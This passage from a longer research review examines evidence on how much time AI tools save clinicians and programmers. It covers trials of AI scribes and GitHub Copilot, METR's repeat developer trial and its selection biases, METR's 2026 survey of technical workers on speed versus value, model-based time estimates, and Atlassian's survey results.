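The trial does show how a careful doctor could overestimate the saving. According to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, Nabla users' time per note fell 15%, from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds. But the control group, which had no scribe, also got faster by 18 seconds. A Nabla user who remembered both times correctly and credited the scribe with the whole change would have estimated a 15% saving, compared with the trial's estimate of 9.5%.

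*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) describes a trial at the University of Wisconsin that ran from August 2024 to March 2025. The 66 participants, who were doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, started using an AI scribe called Abridge in three waves, six weeks apart. The researchers randomized the order so they could compare people who had the scribe with people still waiting for it.

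Clinicians spent 0.36 fewer hours a day on notes with the scribe, or about 22 minutes, and their exhaustion scores fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale. Removing a few extreme values from the logs reduced the time saving to about 20 minutes. UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being* rounds the 22 minutes up to 30.

Cheng (2026) reports in *Ambient artificial intelligence effectively reduced work exhaustion among healthcare providers* that perceived efficiency improved with the scribe in Afshar and Baumann's trial. But an efficiency rating can't be converted into minutes, so this trial can't be used to measure a perception gap either.

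The trial comes closest to comparing perceived and measured time savings in its findings on after-hours work. In interviews with ten participants after the trial, such work was described as "rare" since they had adopted the scribe. With extreme values removed, the logs for all 66 participants show a drop of about 11 minutes a day, with a confidence interval that reached zero. The interviewees used the scribe for most of their appointments, so they may well have saved more time than the average participant.

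Other studies add little certainty about the time savings. The meta-analysis *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* rates the evidence that AI scribes save documentation time as low-certainty, and its pooled estimate is compatible with anything from a large saving to a moderate increase.

### Doctors' own reports of time saved

Doctors answered more direct questions about time in two studies without random assignment. *Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes* (2026) covers 310 doctors at the University of California, San Francisco, who chose to adopt a scribe. About three months later, 252 of them answered a survey question about time spent on documentation, and 86.5% of those who answered said the scribe had reduced it.

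Average time on notes fell in the logs, as the doctors had reported, from 22.2 to 17.3 minutes per hour of scheduled appointments. The study had no control group, so it is unclear how much of the fall was due to the scribe. It is also unclear whether the doctors overestimated the saving, because they gave answers such as "somewhat decreases time" rather than percentages.

The doctors' answers poorly predicted which of them had saved time. The researchers estimated that a doctor whose logged time hadn't changed had a 31% chance of saying that the scribe significantly reduced it. The chance rose only to 43% for a doctor who had cut 20 minutes per scheduled hour, nearly as much as the average doctor had spent on notes before using the scribe. The researchers found no statistically clear link between the perceived and logged changes.

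This may be partly due to what the logs measure. In the survey, doctors reported what effect they thought the scribe had, while the logs show only how each doctor's time changed between two periods. A doctor who started seeing more complicated patients could have spent as long on notes as before and still been right that the scribe was saving time. Differences like this would weaken the link between survey answers and logged time even if every doctor had judged the scribe's effect perfectly.

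Harvey, Morita and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, found a more striking contrast between reported and logged time among 79 clinicians in Hawaii. Before a three-month pilot, 25 of them said they spent at least eight hours a week on medical records outside clinic hours. At the end, six said so. But logged work in the evenings and at weekends fell by 3.6 minutes a day, or 18 minutes over five days, and that drop may be due to chance.

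Harvey and colleagues thought the clinicians might have misjudged their time, but the clinicians' reports and the logs are hard to compare. The logs cover only the 45 who used the scribe most. On weekdays, they count work as after-hours only before 7:00 a.m. or after 5:30 p.m., so someone who finished seeing patients at 4:00 p.m. and wrote notes until 5:00 p.m. would have reported an hour that the logs left out. Harvey and colleagues also contrast the hours that clinicians said they saved each week with a logged saving of 13.6 minutes a day on notes. Over five days, that is more than an hour, so part of the contrast comes from comparing a week with a day.

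### The 2023 Copilot trial

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) tested an early version of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that at the time mainly suggested the next few lines as a programmer typed. The researchers hired 95 freelance programmers to write a simple web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible and randomly gave about half of them Copilot. Among those who finished, programmers with Copilot took an average of 71 minutes, 55.8% less than the 161 minutes the others took.

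Participants' own estimates of the productivity increase were lower, averaging 35%, and Peng and colleagues concluded that the participants had underestimated Copilot's benefit.

The size of the underestimate depends on what the participants meant by productivity. If they meant 35% less time, their estimate was about 21 percentage points too low. If they meant 35% more work in the same time, which is equivalent to 26% less time for the same work, it was about 30 points too low. Under the second reading, a programmer who finished in 71 minutes with Copilot would have guessed that the job took about 96 minutes without it, but the control group needed 161.

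The Copilot trial is weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that users always overestimate AI. The 95% confidence interval for the time saving ran from 21% to 89%, so the participants' estimate could have been about right. In Becker and colleagues' trial, by contrast, the developers' final estimate was well outside the interval. The Copilot trial also used one small task with no existing code to understand, and three of the four researchers worked for GitHub or its owner Microsoft, which sell Copilot. The trial shows little about the coding agents of late 2026.

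Even so, nothing in the trial suggests that the programmers overestimated how much Copilot helped them, which counts against explaining the perception gap by effort alone. Copilot saved them typing, which should have made the work feel easier. If effort alone explained the gap, they should also have exaggerated the time saved.

Their estimates were also close to those of Becker and colleagues' developers, although the results were very different. A 35% increase in productivity is equivalent to a 26% time saving, and the developers in the later trial believed they had saved 20%. The first group had apparently saved more than half its time, while the developers in the later trial had apparently lost some. People may settle on a moderate, plausible figure whatever happened, and so overestimate AI when it helps little and underestimate it when it helps a lot. Two trials with different questions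 can't establish this, and the forecasts of a 57% saving on short tasks were not moderate.

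## The repeat trial of 2025–26 and why its numbers are unreliable

In August 2025, METR began a second trial to measure how much newer AI tools helped programmers. The raw results suggest the tools saved time. But Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, called the data an unreliable signal of AI's effect, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without it.

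### More developers and newer tools

The repeat trial had 57 developers, ten from the first trial and 47 new ones, with a median of ten years' experience. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories, compared with 246 tasks in the first trial. The new recruits came from a wider range of open-source projects, some smaller and less mature. Developers again described each task before a coin flip decided whether they could use AI on it, then logged their time. METR cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50.

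During 2025, more open-source developers started using coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. METR (2026) gave separate estimates for returning and new developers, which are shown here beside the first trial's result.

| Group | Change in completion time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, all 16 developers | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
| Repeat trial, 10 returning developers | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
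| Repeat trial, 47 new developers | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

Both intervals from the repeat trial include zero, so AI may have saved either group no time. The returning developers' interval barely overlaps the first trial's, which suggests that something changed. But the 19% figure covers all 16 original developers and the 18% figure covers only the ten who came back, so the change may partly reflect who returned.

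The small saving for new developers is a little surprising, because Becker and colleagues had thought AI might help more on small, new projects, and the new group had more of those. But the intervals are wide enough that the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

By April 2026, people were posting online that METR had found an 18% productivity boost. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, pointed out that METR had not claimed this. The posts also confused time saved with productivity, since taking 18% less time means working about 22% faster, and they left out that the figure came from ten people.

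### Missing developers and missing tasks

The main problem is a selection effect, which distorts a study's results when the people or tasks left out differ from those included. A growing share of developers told METR that they wouldn't want to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour on tasks they chose themselves. One developer from the first trial wanted to help but was "torn" about returning, saying "I really like using AI!" If AI helps the developers who decline more than those who join, the trial will underestimate the average time saved.

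In METR's surveys, between 30% and 50% of the developers who did join said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. If those figures are right, AI would have saved 90% of the time on each such task.

Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten tasks. Eight are ordinary and take 100 minutes each without AI and 90 with it. The other two suit an agent very well and take 300 minutes each without AI and 60 with it. The developer submits the eight ordinary tasks and keeps the other two out of the trial.

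| Tasks counted | Average without AI | Average with AI | Change in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 140 minutes | 84 minutes | 40% less |
| The eight submitted | 100 minutes | 90 minutes | 10% less |

The trial would measure a 10% saving when the true figure for the developer's work is 40%. The coin flip can't correct this, because it only balances the tasks that developers submit. Recruiting more developers who behave the same way would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong figure of 10%.

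The example assumes that the developer is right about the two withheld tasks. Suppose instead that those tasks only felt quicker with AI, and actually took 330 minutes with it and 300 without. The true saving across all ten tasks would then be about 1%, and the trial's 10% would be too high.

METR thinks its estimates probably understate AI's benefit. This conclusion relies on developers' beliefs about AI, which the first trial showed to be unreliable. But it can hold even if developers misjudge how much time AI saves, as long as they have some idea of which tasks it helps with most. They did in the first trial, where AI slowed them down less on tasks where they had forecast larger savings.

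The lower pay probably made selection bias worse, because developers had less reason to put up with working without AI. This would also make the measured saving too small if the people and tasks that dropped out were those that AI helps most. METR concluded from its interviews and surveys that higher expectations of AI mattered more than pay. The trial can't separate the two effects, because METR cut the pay while the tools were improving.

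METR judged that selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the error. But the missing developers probably include the heaviest users of AI, whose habits may best predict how other programmers will work later.

### Unfinished tasks and uneven quality

Some developers were less likely to finish a task if the coin flip ruled out AI, and one finished none of those tasks. This differs from withholding a task, which removes it from both sides of the comparison. If developers abandon the slowest tasks only when they can't use AI, the remaining tasks in the no-AI group will be unusually quick, and the trial will underestimate how much time AI saves. Adjusting for developers' forecasts would correct some of this bias, but not the part caused by tasks that turned out to be harder than expected.

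Some developers also told METR that the quality of their code, or how many tests and how much documentation they wrote, depended on whether they had AI. The time comparison understates AI's benefit if developers used it to write extra tests, and overstates it if they saved time by accepting sloppier code.

METR considered these problems less serious than the missing developers and tasks. It took the same view of another problem, that some developers took on different kinds of work when they had agents. Comparing times for one list of tasks can't measure what they gained or lost by changing the list.

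### Timing work with several agents

When developers work on something else while an agent runs, the way they log the overlapping time can change the result a lot.

When developers run several agents at once, their time logs can make AI look either less or more helpful than it is, depending on what they count. Suppose three tasks would each take an hour without AI. A developer gives each one to an agent, moves between them, and finishes all three in 90 minutes, half the time they would have taken by hand. If the developer logs 90 minutes for every task, the total is 270 minutes, compared with 180 without AI, and AI appears to have made the work take 50% longer. If the developer logs only the ten minutes spent writing instructions for each task, AI appears to have saved 83% of the time, because the log leaves out the time spent checking the results.

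When METR studied records of its own staff's agent sessions, it divided each day into ten-minute windows to avoid counting the same time twice. A window counted once if the person typed at least one message, however many sessions were open. To estimate the time spent on each session, METR split the window equally between the sessions in use. The method gives a sensible total for the day but only a rough time for each task, because people don't divide their attention equally. It also counts one short message as ten minutes of work and misses time spent reading code without typing.

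In January 2026, six of the seven staff members in that study averaged between 1.05 and 1.52 main agents at a time, counting only periods when they had at least one running. The seventh averaged 2.32, often had ten or more terminal sessions open, and sometimes left agents to work alone for one to three hours or more. He also had the largest estimated time saving, though this doesn't show that running more agents caused it.

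Even perfect time logs wouldn't fully solve the problem if participants had to do one task at a time, because they couldn't benefit from working in parallel. METR's researcher suggested letting participants work on several tasks at once, or giving them larger tasks that they could divide between agents. In the invented example, a trial could randomise the three tasks as a batch and compare 90 minutes with 180. But the three tasks would then provide only one observation, so the trial would need more work from each person to be as precise.

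### An outside look at the data

METR published the data, and a blogger reanalysed it to see how much AI's effect varied. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 6% time saving across the whole sample. The estimated saving was 12% on tasks that developers had forecast would take at least an hour less with AI, and 5% on the rest.

The difference fits METR's argument that developers had some idea of where AI would help, and that the tasks they withheld would therefore have shown larger savings. But it is weak evidence, because TFD didn't calculate how uncertain the estimates were and chose the one-hour cutoff after some experimentation, partly for the larger difference it produced. A cutoff in minutes also favours long tasks, since AI can't save an hour on a 40-minute task.

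TFD also used a model that allows the effect to vary by developer. The largest estimated saving for any developer was 25%.

To estimate roughly how much selection might matter, TFD assumed that half of all tasks and half of all developers were missing. It assigned the missing tasks the higher time savings seen on tasks with optimistic forecasts, and the missing developers the time savings of the person AI had helped most. This raised the overall estimate to about 20%.

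The calculation is generous in treating half of all tasks as missing, since METR found only that up to half of developers had withheld some tasks. But it may be far too cautious in assuming that the missing work resembles the best results in the data. The developer who avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it described a saving much larger than 25%. TFD acknowledged that no such calculation can truly correct for unobserved work, and did not offer the 20% as a best guess.

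### Other ways to measure the effect

METR listed six approaches it might use instead. Each avoids some of the repeat trial's problems but has a cost of its own.

| Approach | What it would improve | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter, more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay | More people might accept working without AI and finish their tasks | More expensive, and a short burst of work may not be typical |
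| Records of ordinary work | Nobody has to give up AI | No comparison group |
| Questionnaires, along with studies of how people spend their time | Cheap, and can cover all of someone's work | People still have to imagine working without AI |
| Fixed tasks that researchers assign | Developers can't withhold tasks | The tasks may differ from people's real work |
| Tests of agents working alone | No need for human participants | Don't measure how much faster people become |
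| Assigning each person to work always with or always without AI | Less reason to withhold particular tasks | Keen AI users may refuse to join, and estimates are less precise |

Assigning each programmer to one group would have made the repeat trial less precise, because it would have had 57 random assignments instead of more than 800. Programmers differ a lot in speed, and with so few in each group, those differences could hide the effect of AI.

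Records of ordinary work are plentiful, but it is hard to tell what caused the patterns in them. The research organisation Epoch AI studied 41 contributors to a code repository and estimated the effort behind each day's work. The share of days rated at 12 hours or more rose from 7% in the third quarter of 2025 to 25% in the second quarter of 2026. This suggests that AI was helping, but Epoch AI noted that it had no comparison group of engineers working without AI. Contributors may also have changed how they worked for other reasons. According to *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026), studies that compare code from different agents also can't isolate the effect of the tool unless they account for who used each agent and which model it ran.

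Fixed tasks solve the problem of withheld work, but according to the same paper, they don't show whether developers get more done in their actual jobs. They also don't help if people refuse to join the group that works without AI.

In METR's fixed-task pilot from November 2026, nobody had to give up AI. Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud, who ran it, found that people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what people with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. That is 1.8 times as fast, or 45% less time.

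This is much stronger evidence of improvement between models than the change between METR's two earlier trials, because everyone did the same task with a randomly assigned model. But it covers only one task, which may suit AI unusually well.

### Why refusal doesn't measure speed

Developers turned down $50 an hour for work they could choose, half of which they would have had to do without AI. They may have refused because they did not want to give up AI, but they may also have found the pay too low or taking part too much trouble.

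People can refuse to work without AI for very different reasons. One might save ten hours a week with it, while another saves no time but finds the work less tiring. A developer in the repeat trial said that doing too much by hand would make their head "explode", and compared it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. That describes both slowness and discomfort, and a refusal alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

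The developers who kept using Cursor after the first trial showed that people can value a tool that doesn't make them faster. Refusing to work without AI is good evidence that people want it, but forecasters can't tell from the number of refusals how many hours it saves.

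## The 2026 survey of technical workers, and why speed is not value

As one alternative to another trial, METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. It asked how much faster AI made them work and, separately, how much more valuable it made their work. The median answer was 3 times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on the question.

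METR told people to judge value by what "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable", and asked about it in three ways:

- how many months they would have needed without AI to produce work as valuable as last month's
- how many copies of themselves, all without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them
- what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI

The months and fraction questions gave noticeably different answers, which surprised METR because the answers should match. Someone who would have needed two months without AI to match last month's work should also say that they would have produced about half the value without it. So the wording of the question accounts for some of the spread between 1.4 and 2. METR had also expected the copies question to produce higher numbers than the months question, because several people sharing a job lose time coordinating,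 but it found no clear sign of this.

For one question, respondents also gave figures for other years. The median was 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and respondents expected 2.5 times for March 2027.

METR noted that the 2025 figure roughly matches what developers in its first trial believed. They forecast that AI would save 24% of their time, which is equivalent to working about 32% faster. But AI slowed them down, so the match shows only that the two groups had similar beliefs. The survey respondents were also looking back a year, and may have chosen a number that made their progress since then look steady.

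### Who answered and how METR checked the answers

METR recruited respondents from GitHub, X, university directories, and its own staff and their contacts. Only about 2% of the people it emailed took part. METR warned that people who finish such a survey may have thought a lot about AI or have unusual views on it. Half of the respondents regularly used Claude Code, and 37% were academics or PhD students, so they don't represent programmers in general. Respondents who used AI more also reported larger gains in value, perhaps because AI helps heavy users more, or because people who think highly of AI use it more.

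To find careless answers, METR gave each response points for problems such as contradicting itself or claiming more experience with AI agents than with AI tools overall. The most common problem was that the minimum shares of the working week given for different activities added up to 150% or more. METR removed the 10 worst of the 359 responses. Most of its main results would have been similar with a stricter or looser cutoff, but the median for speed could change.

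These checks can't detect someone who overestimates AI's help by the same amount in every answer. METR also asked what people would give up to keep their AI tools for a month, and the median answer came to 29% of salary. METR considered this weak evidence, though it seems consistent with large gains in value. A language model had guessed the salaries from each person's employer and location, and some people's answers exceeded their estimated pay. Most of the value of an employee's extra work also goes to the employer, so what the employee would pay for AI is a poor measure of that value.

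METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They knew about the gap between perceived and measured speed in the first trial, and METR leaned weakly towards thinking this knowledge had made their answers more accurate. But they may have overcorrected, or AI may help less with the work they do.

METR also looked closely at the seven people who put their value gain at 10 times or more on at least two questions. It could inspect public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Two others described agents doing things that METR doubted agents could do. One seemed to have agents producing an impressive amount of work, though METR thought this showed greater speed or output, not greater value. The remaining two gave too little information to judge. This was an informal review of the most extreme answers, so it provides little evidence about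 the typical respondent.

### How an accurate speedup can overstate value

A worker can report a speedup correctly and still give a misleading idea of what AI has contributed. METR gives the example of an academic who spends four hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long, or 120 hours, by hand. If AI makes no difference to the other 36 hours, the week's work would have taken 156 hours without AI, so the academic can truthfully report working 3.9 times as fast.

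But the academic would not have spent three weeks building that website by hand. Without AI, they would have spent the four hours on something else, so AI's contribution is the difference in value between the website and that other work. METR uses the term "task substitution" for people moving their time towards tasks that AI has made quicker.

In its note on how workers change their tasks, METR distinguishes three kinds of uplift. Uplift on old tasks is how many times faster AI makes the work that someone would have done without it. Uplift on new tasks is how many times longer the work they do now would take without AI. Value uplift compares the worth of what they produce with and without AI, allowing for the change in tasks. Under certain assumptions,

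uplift on old tasks ≤ value uplift ≤ uplift on new tasks

METR illustrates this with an engineer who works eight hours a day, four on documents and four on pull requests (proposed changes to code). A document or a pull request takes an hour without AI. AI halves the time for a pull request but doesn't help with documents, and the engineer still spends four hours a day on each kind of work.

| Day's work | Documents | Pull requests | Time without AI | Time with AI |
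|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 4 | 4 | 8 hours | 6 hours |
| New tasks | 4 | 8 | 12 hours | 8 hours |

Uplift is 33% on old tasks (8 ÷ 6) and 50% on new tasks (12 ÷ 8). To calculate value uplift, METR assumes that a day's work is worth the square root of the number of documents times the number of pull requests, so a balanced mix is worth more than a large number of one kind. Value then rises 41%, from √(4 × 4) = 4 to √(4 × 8) = 5.66.

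If the engineer always chooses the most valuable mix of work, the increase in value has to fall between the other two figures. With AI, the engineer could do the old tasks in six hours and use the remaining two for more of the same mix, producing 33% more of everything. The engineer chose a different mix, so it must be worth at least 33% more than the old one. Without AI, the engineer could complete only two-thirds of the new mix in eight hours. The engineer did the old tasks instead, so they must have been worth at least two-thirds as much as the new mix, and value can't have risen by more than 50%.

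The three figures differ more when AI cuts the time a task takes more sharply. In METR's more extreme example, a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it, while a document always takes one hour. The engineer still divides the day equally between the two, so the number of pull requests rises from 0.8 to 4 a day.

| Day's work | Documents | Pull requests | Time without AI | Time with AI |
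|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 4 | 0.8 | 8 hours | 4.8 hours |
| New tasks | 4 | 4 | 24 hours | 8 hours |

Uplift is now 67% on old tasks, 200% on new tasks and 124% in value. The engineer could accurately say that today's work would have taken three times as long without AI, although its value has only slightly more than doubled.

These numbers are close to the survey's medians of 3 times for speed and up to 2 times for value, so the respondents could have judged both correctly, though they could also have exaggerated both. METR expected the difference between speed and value to be even larger, because it thought many people would use AI for things they would never have done before.

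METR calls such work "Cadillac tasks" when it adds little value and people do it only because AI has made it easy. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026), which sets out the mathematics behind METR's note, shows that in such cases uplift on new tasks can overstate the gain in value without limit. One of the two started making personal apps once an AI model could produce a working one in a single attempt. Each app might have taken months by hand, but he had made almost none before, which suggests that they weren't worth much to him compared with the effort. Cunningham and Whitfill think this overstatement may partly explain why workers say AI makes them 2 to 10 times as productive while economic growth remains modest.

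### When value falls outside the limits

The proof by Cunningham and Whitfill assumes that people choose the most valuable work for the time they have, and that doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much. The second assumption can easily fail in real jobs. If the engineer's team needs only four documents and four pull requests a day, AI would free two hours, and uplift on old tasks would still be 33%, but value uplift would be zero.

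People can also spend time on the wrong tasks because they misjudge where AI helps. Suppose AI lengthens a pull request from 60 minutes to 75, but an engineer believes it halves the time and so moves two hours a day from documents to pull requests. The engineer now produces two documents and 4.8 pull requests a day. By METR's formula, the day's value falls by 23%, which is more than the slowdown on either the old mix of tasks (11%) or the new mix (15%).

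METR gives other reasons why the ordering might fail. People may use AI on tasks where it doesn't help yet, to learn how to use it, and their employers may not reward them for doing the most valuable work. The division of a job into tasks is also partly arbitrary. METR thinks uplift could sometimes be lower on new tasks than on old ones.

### Using a model to estimate the time without AI

In METR's study of its own staff's agent sessions, researcher Amy Deng used 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven staff members. GPT-4o summarised the long ones, then GPT-5 estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have taken to produce the same successful results by hand, a figure that workers find hard to judge themselves. Deng told GPT-5 to exclude failed attempts, abandoned requests and time spent setting up agents, then divided its estimates by the time each person had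 spent working with Claude Code.

The results ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times once METR allowed for day-to-day variation. The best single estimate was 2.1 times for the lowest person and 11.6 times for the highest.

Deng compared GPT-5's estimates of how long work would have taken without AI with 34 human estimates. They typically differed by a factor of two or three, but the model was good at telling long tasks from short ones. The human estimates were also guesses, because nobody had done the work without AI, and staff made 26 of them about their own sessions. The comparison therefore shows how closely the model agrees with people, who may be wrong.

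In most of these cases, the model's estimate was higher than the human one. Deng also asked several staff members, at the end of a few working days, how many times faster Claude Code had made them. Every answer was below the model's best estimate for that person, and most were below its 90% confidence interval. Neither number came from timing the work without AI, so the gap doesn't show that the staff underestimated it. METR's staff may also have been unusually cautious, as they were in the survey.

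Deng had several reasons to think the model's estimates were too high. The model tended to count a task as successful if the user quit without complaining. It read each transcript separately, so it could count the same work twice if someone started again in a new session. It also estimated how long a general experienced engineer would take, but staff often do work they specialise in and would finish faster.

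Even a perfect estimate of the time without AI would overstate value if people were doing tasks they would otherwise have skipped. In a small sample from one staff member, such tasks made up about 47% of the estimated time without AI. The largest ratio Deng found was 196, for a session in which a user asked an agent, in two messages, to evaluate 23 software tools. The model's estimate of the time a person would have needed was 785 minutes, about 13 hours. Someone without AI might have tried three or four of the tools and picked one.

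The transcripts also leave out meetings and other work. If someone works four times as fast during four hours of coding but no faster during four hours of meetings, the day's work would have taken 20 hours without AI, so the overall speedup is 2.5 times. METR calls its estimates a "soft" upper bound because AI could help more with work that the transcripts don't cover, although Deng thought this unlikely for these seven people.

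The same problem affects estimates for whole economies. In a 2025 study that METR discusses, Tamkin and McCrory estimated that the Claude chatbot raises productivity by about 17%. They combined an 80% time saving on the tasks people brought to Claude with the finding that people regularly used it for about 11% of work tasks, weighted by wages. But each "task" is a broad category, such as preparing reports and letters. If people bring Claude only the memos it can write quickly, the 80% saving doesn't apply to the rest of the category. METR thinks the 17% estimate is probably too high.

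### Code changes at OpenAI

Epoch AI adapted Deng's method to study 41 contributors to the public code of OpenAI's Codex. It had no transcripts, so it used 7,524 pull requests that the project accepted between April 2025 and June 2026. Three language models read each change and estimated how many hours an experienced engineer would need to write it without AI. Epoch AI took the middle estimate and divided those hours among the days the contributor worked on the change.

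It then looked for days on which one person had produced more than 24 hours' worth of work, which nobody could do by hand.

| Quarter | Days of work studied | Days worth 24 hours or more |
|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 (partial) | 101 | 2.0% |
| July–September 2025 | 422 | 0.7% |
| October–December 2025 | 578 | 1.0% |
| January–March 2026 | 913 | 5.1% |
| April–June 2026 (partial) | 844 | 8.2% |

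Epoch AI's headline comparison is the rise from 2% to 8%, but the 2% is based on only two days of data because the project had just started. The increase in 2026 is clearer because it is based on many more days.

The actual amount of work done in those days is less clear. The three models ranked the changes in nearly the same order of size, but for a typical change, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. If the middle estimate was also 2.5 times too high, a day estimated at 24 hours of work contained less than ten. Epoch AI could still detect a rise if the error stayed the same over time, but not if AI gradually made code longer or more elaborate in ways that inflated the models' estimates of effort.

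Epoch AI describes the implied saving as an upper bound, because without AI the engineers would have built less or found a simpler design instead of writing all the same code by hand. The study also didn't record how many hours the contributors worked, so its data can't show how many times faster they were.

### Comparing surveys with experiments

METR notes that surveys have generally found larger productivity gains than experiments have, but that it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from people's misjudgements. Most of the relevant experiments used tools from 2024 or earlier, while most of the surveys date from 2025 or later, when AI could do much more. People in the surveys may therefore have reported larger gains partly because they had better tools.

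Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed 45 studies of programmers using AI. For the 27 that explicitly studied productivity, they recorded whether each result was good or bad for AI, and whether it came from people's perceptions or from what researchers observed, such as time or code.

| Type of result | Positive | Negative | No effect | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
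| Perceived (90 results) | 71% | 7% | 17% | 6% |
| Objective (77 results) | 55% | 14% | 30% | 1% |

Perceived results were more favourable, as we would expect if there were a perception gap. But the table doesn't measure the size of any gap. It counts a small benefit and a large one equally, and the two rows cover different mixes of studies, tools and outcomes. Wittig and colleagues also took several results from some papers, so they treated their statistical tests as exploratory.

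Part of the difference may come from how researchers write their questions. Wittig and colleagues give the example of asking whether people agree that "My productivity is improved using the AI tool". Someone whom AI has slowed down can only disagree, just like someone who has noticed no difference, so a survey like this can fail to record harm even when respondents know about it.

*Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026), a broader, non-systematic review, found a gap of roughly 70 percentage points between the largest gains that workers and AI vendors reported and the worst independently measured effect. This exaggerates the disagreement because it mixes different scales. For example, a reported 50% gain in productivity means a task takes 33% less time, which is 52 points away from a 19% increase in time, not 69.

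They argue that a self-report study at Anthropic and METR's first trial got different results only because they measured differently, since both involved similar models. But the people, projects and tasks also differed. The strongest evidence for a perception gap in their review is METR's first trial, which compared the same people's beliefs with their working times.

Michels and colleagues also misread METR's repeat trial. They write that it left the original group's result essentially unchanged, apparently because they mistook the returning developers' 18% time saving for a slowdown. Correcting this error removes one of the negative results that made independent trials look so different from self-reports, although METR considered the saving unreliable.

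### The fall in Atlassian's survey

Surveys can also disagree about the direction of change. In 2026, the share of developers who told the software company Atlassian that AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26%, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). Inside IT's *Zeitersparnis durch KI in der Softwareentwicklung sinkt* (2026) gives the new figure as 25%.

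METR's respondents recalled the opposite trend. A worker who finishes in 40 hours what would have taken 51 without AI is about 1.3 times as fast. Atlassian's 2025 result is therefore roughly in line with the value gain METR's respondents recalled for March 2025. A year later, METR's median respondent said AI had doubled the value of their work, while only a quarter of Atlassian's developers reported saving at least ten hours.

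The two Atlassian surveys had different samples. Atlassian's *The State of Developer Experience in 2025* (2025) surveyed 3,500 people in six countries in March 2025, half of them managers. The 2026 survey had just over 1,100 developers and about 400 leaders, according to Inside IT. With samples this large, chance could explain only a few points of the fall. A different share of managers is also unlikely to explain it, because 70% of managers in 2025 reported similar savings for their teams.

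The change in respondents could explain everything only if people with smaller savings had grown from about a third of the sample to three-quarters. That is possible, but Atlassian would have had to recruit a very different group.

The wording could matter more. In 2025, Atlassian reported the hours AI saved on manual tasks in five bands. Only 1% chose the lowest, "less than 4 hours". Almost half chose the middle band, 11 to 20 hours, perhaps because they were unsure. Adding an option for no saving, or lowering the top bands, could move many answers below ten hours without any change in people's work. Inside IT doesn't give the 2026 wording, so it is unclear whether Atlassian made either change.

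Atlassian had already compared answers to different questions once, when it described the 68% as a significant jump from 2024. The 2024 survey had asked how much AI improved productivity, with answers from "not at all" to "extremely", which can't be converted into hours.

Even if the wording stayed the same, developers may have changed what they count as time saved. In the 2026 survey, 87% agreed that AI helped them write and deliver code faster, and 65% reported extra work reviewing AI-generated code, according to Inside IT. A developer who finishes coding two hours sooner could say that AI saves two hours or none, whether they spend those hours checking the code or building another feature.

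Michels and colleagues cite data that fit this explanation. Faros AI, which sells software for tracking engineering work, found that among 22,000 developers, completed tasks rose by 34% while time in code review rose by 441%. These records suggest that some of the work has moved from writing code to checking it, although they have no randomly chosen comparison group and time in review may include waiting.

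Inside IT also reports that 72% of respondents agreed that software development involved more friction than before AI, whereas InfoQ reports that 28% experienced noticeably less friction. The two figures add up to 100%, so the 72% may include people who noticed no change.

AI tools improved between the two surveys, so they probably didn't start saving much less time on the same tasks. A mix of new respondents, possibly different wording and a stricter idea of what counts as saved time is more plausible. To separate these causes, Atlassian would need to ask the same people the same question each year and specify whether to subtract time spent checking AI's work.

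## An experiment on whether programmers prefer the assistants that help them most

Comparing work done with and without AI shows how well people judge whether an assistant helps at all. Training on preference data depends instead on whether people prefer the assistant that helps them more. To test that, researchers have to measure both preference and performance across several assistants.

*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether 243 programmers preferred the AI models that helped them most. Models with better benchmark scores tended to make programmers faster, but programmers didn't consistently prefer the models that made them faster.

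### How the experiment worked

The 243 participants had 35 minutes in an online code editor to finish as many Python tasks as they could. Thirty-nine worked without AI, and the rest each used one of seven language models throughout. Three of the models provided autocomplete, which showed a suggestion in grey when the programmer stopped typing for two seconds. The other four answered questions in a chat window.

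The autocomplete models were CodeLlama-7b, the larger CodeLlama-34b and a version of GPT-3.5. The chat models were versions of the same three, plus GPT-4o. Mozannar and colleagues picked these models because their scores differed clearly on benchmarks such as HumanEval, a set of short programming problems that a model solves without human help.

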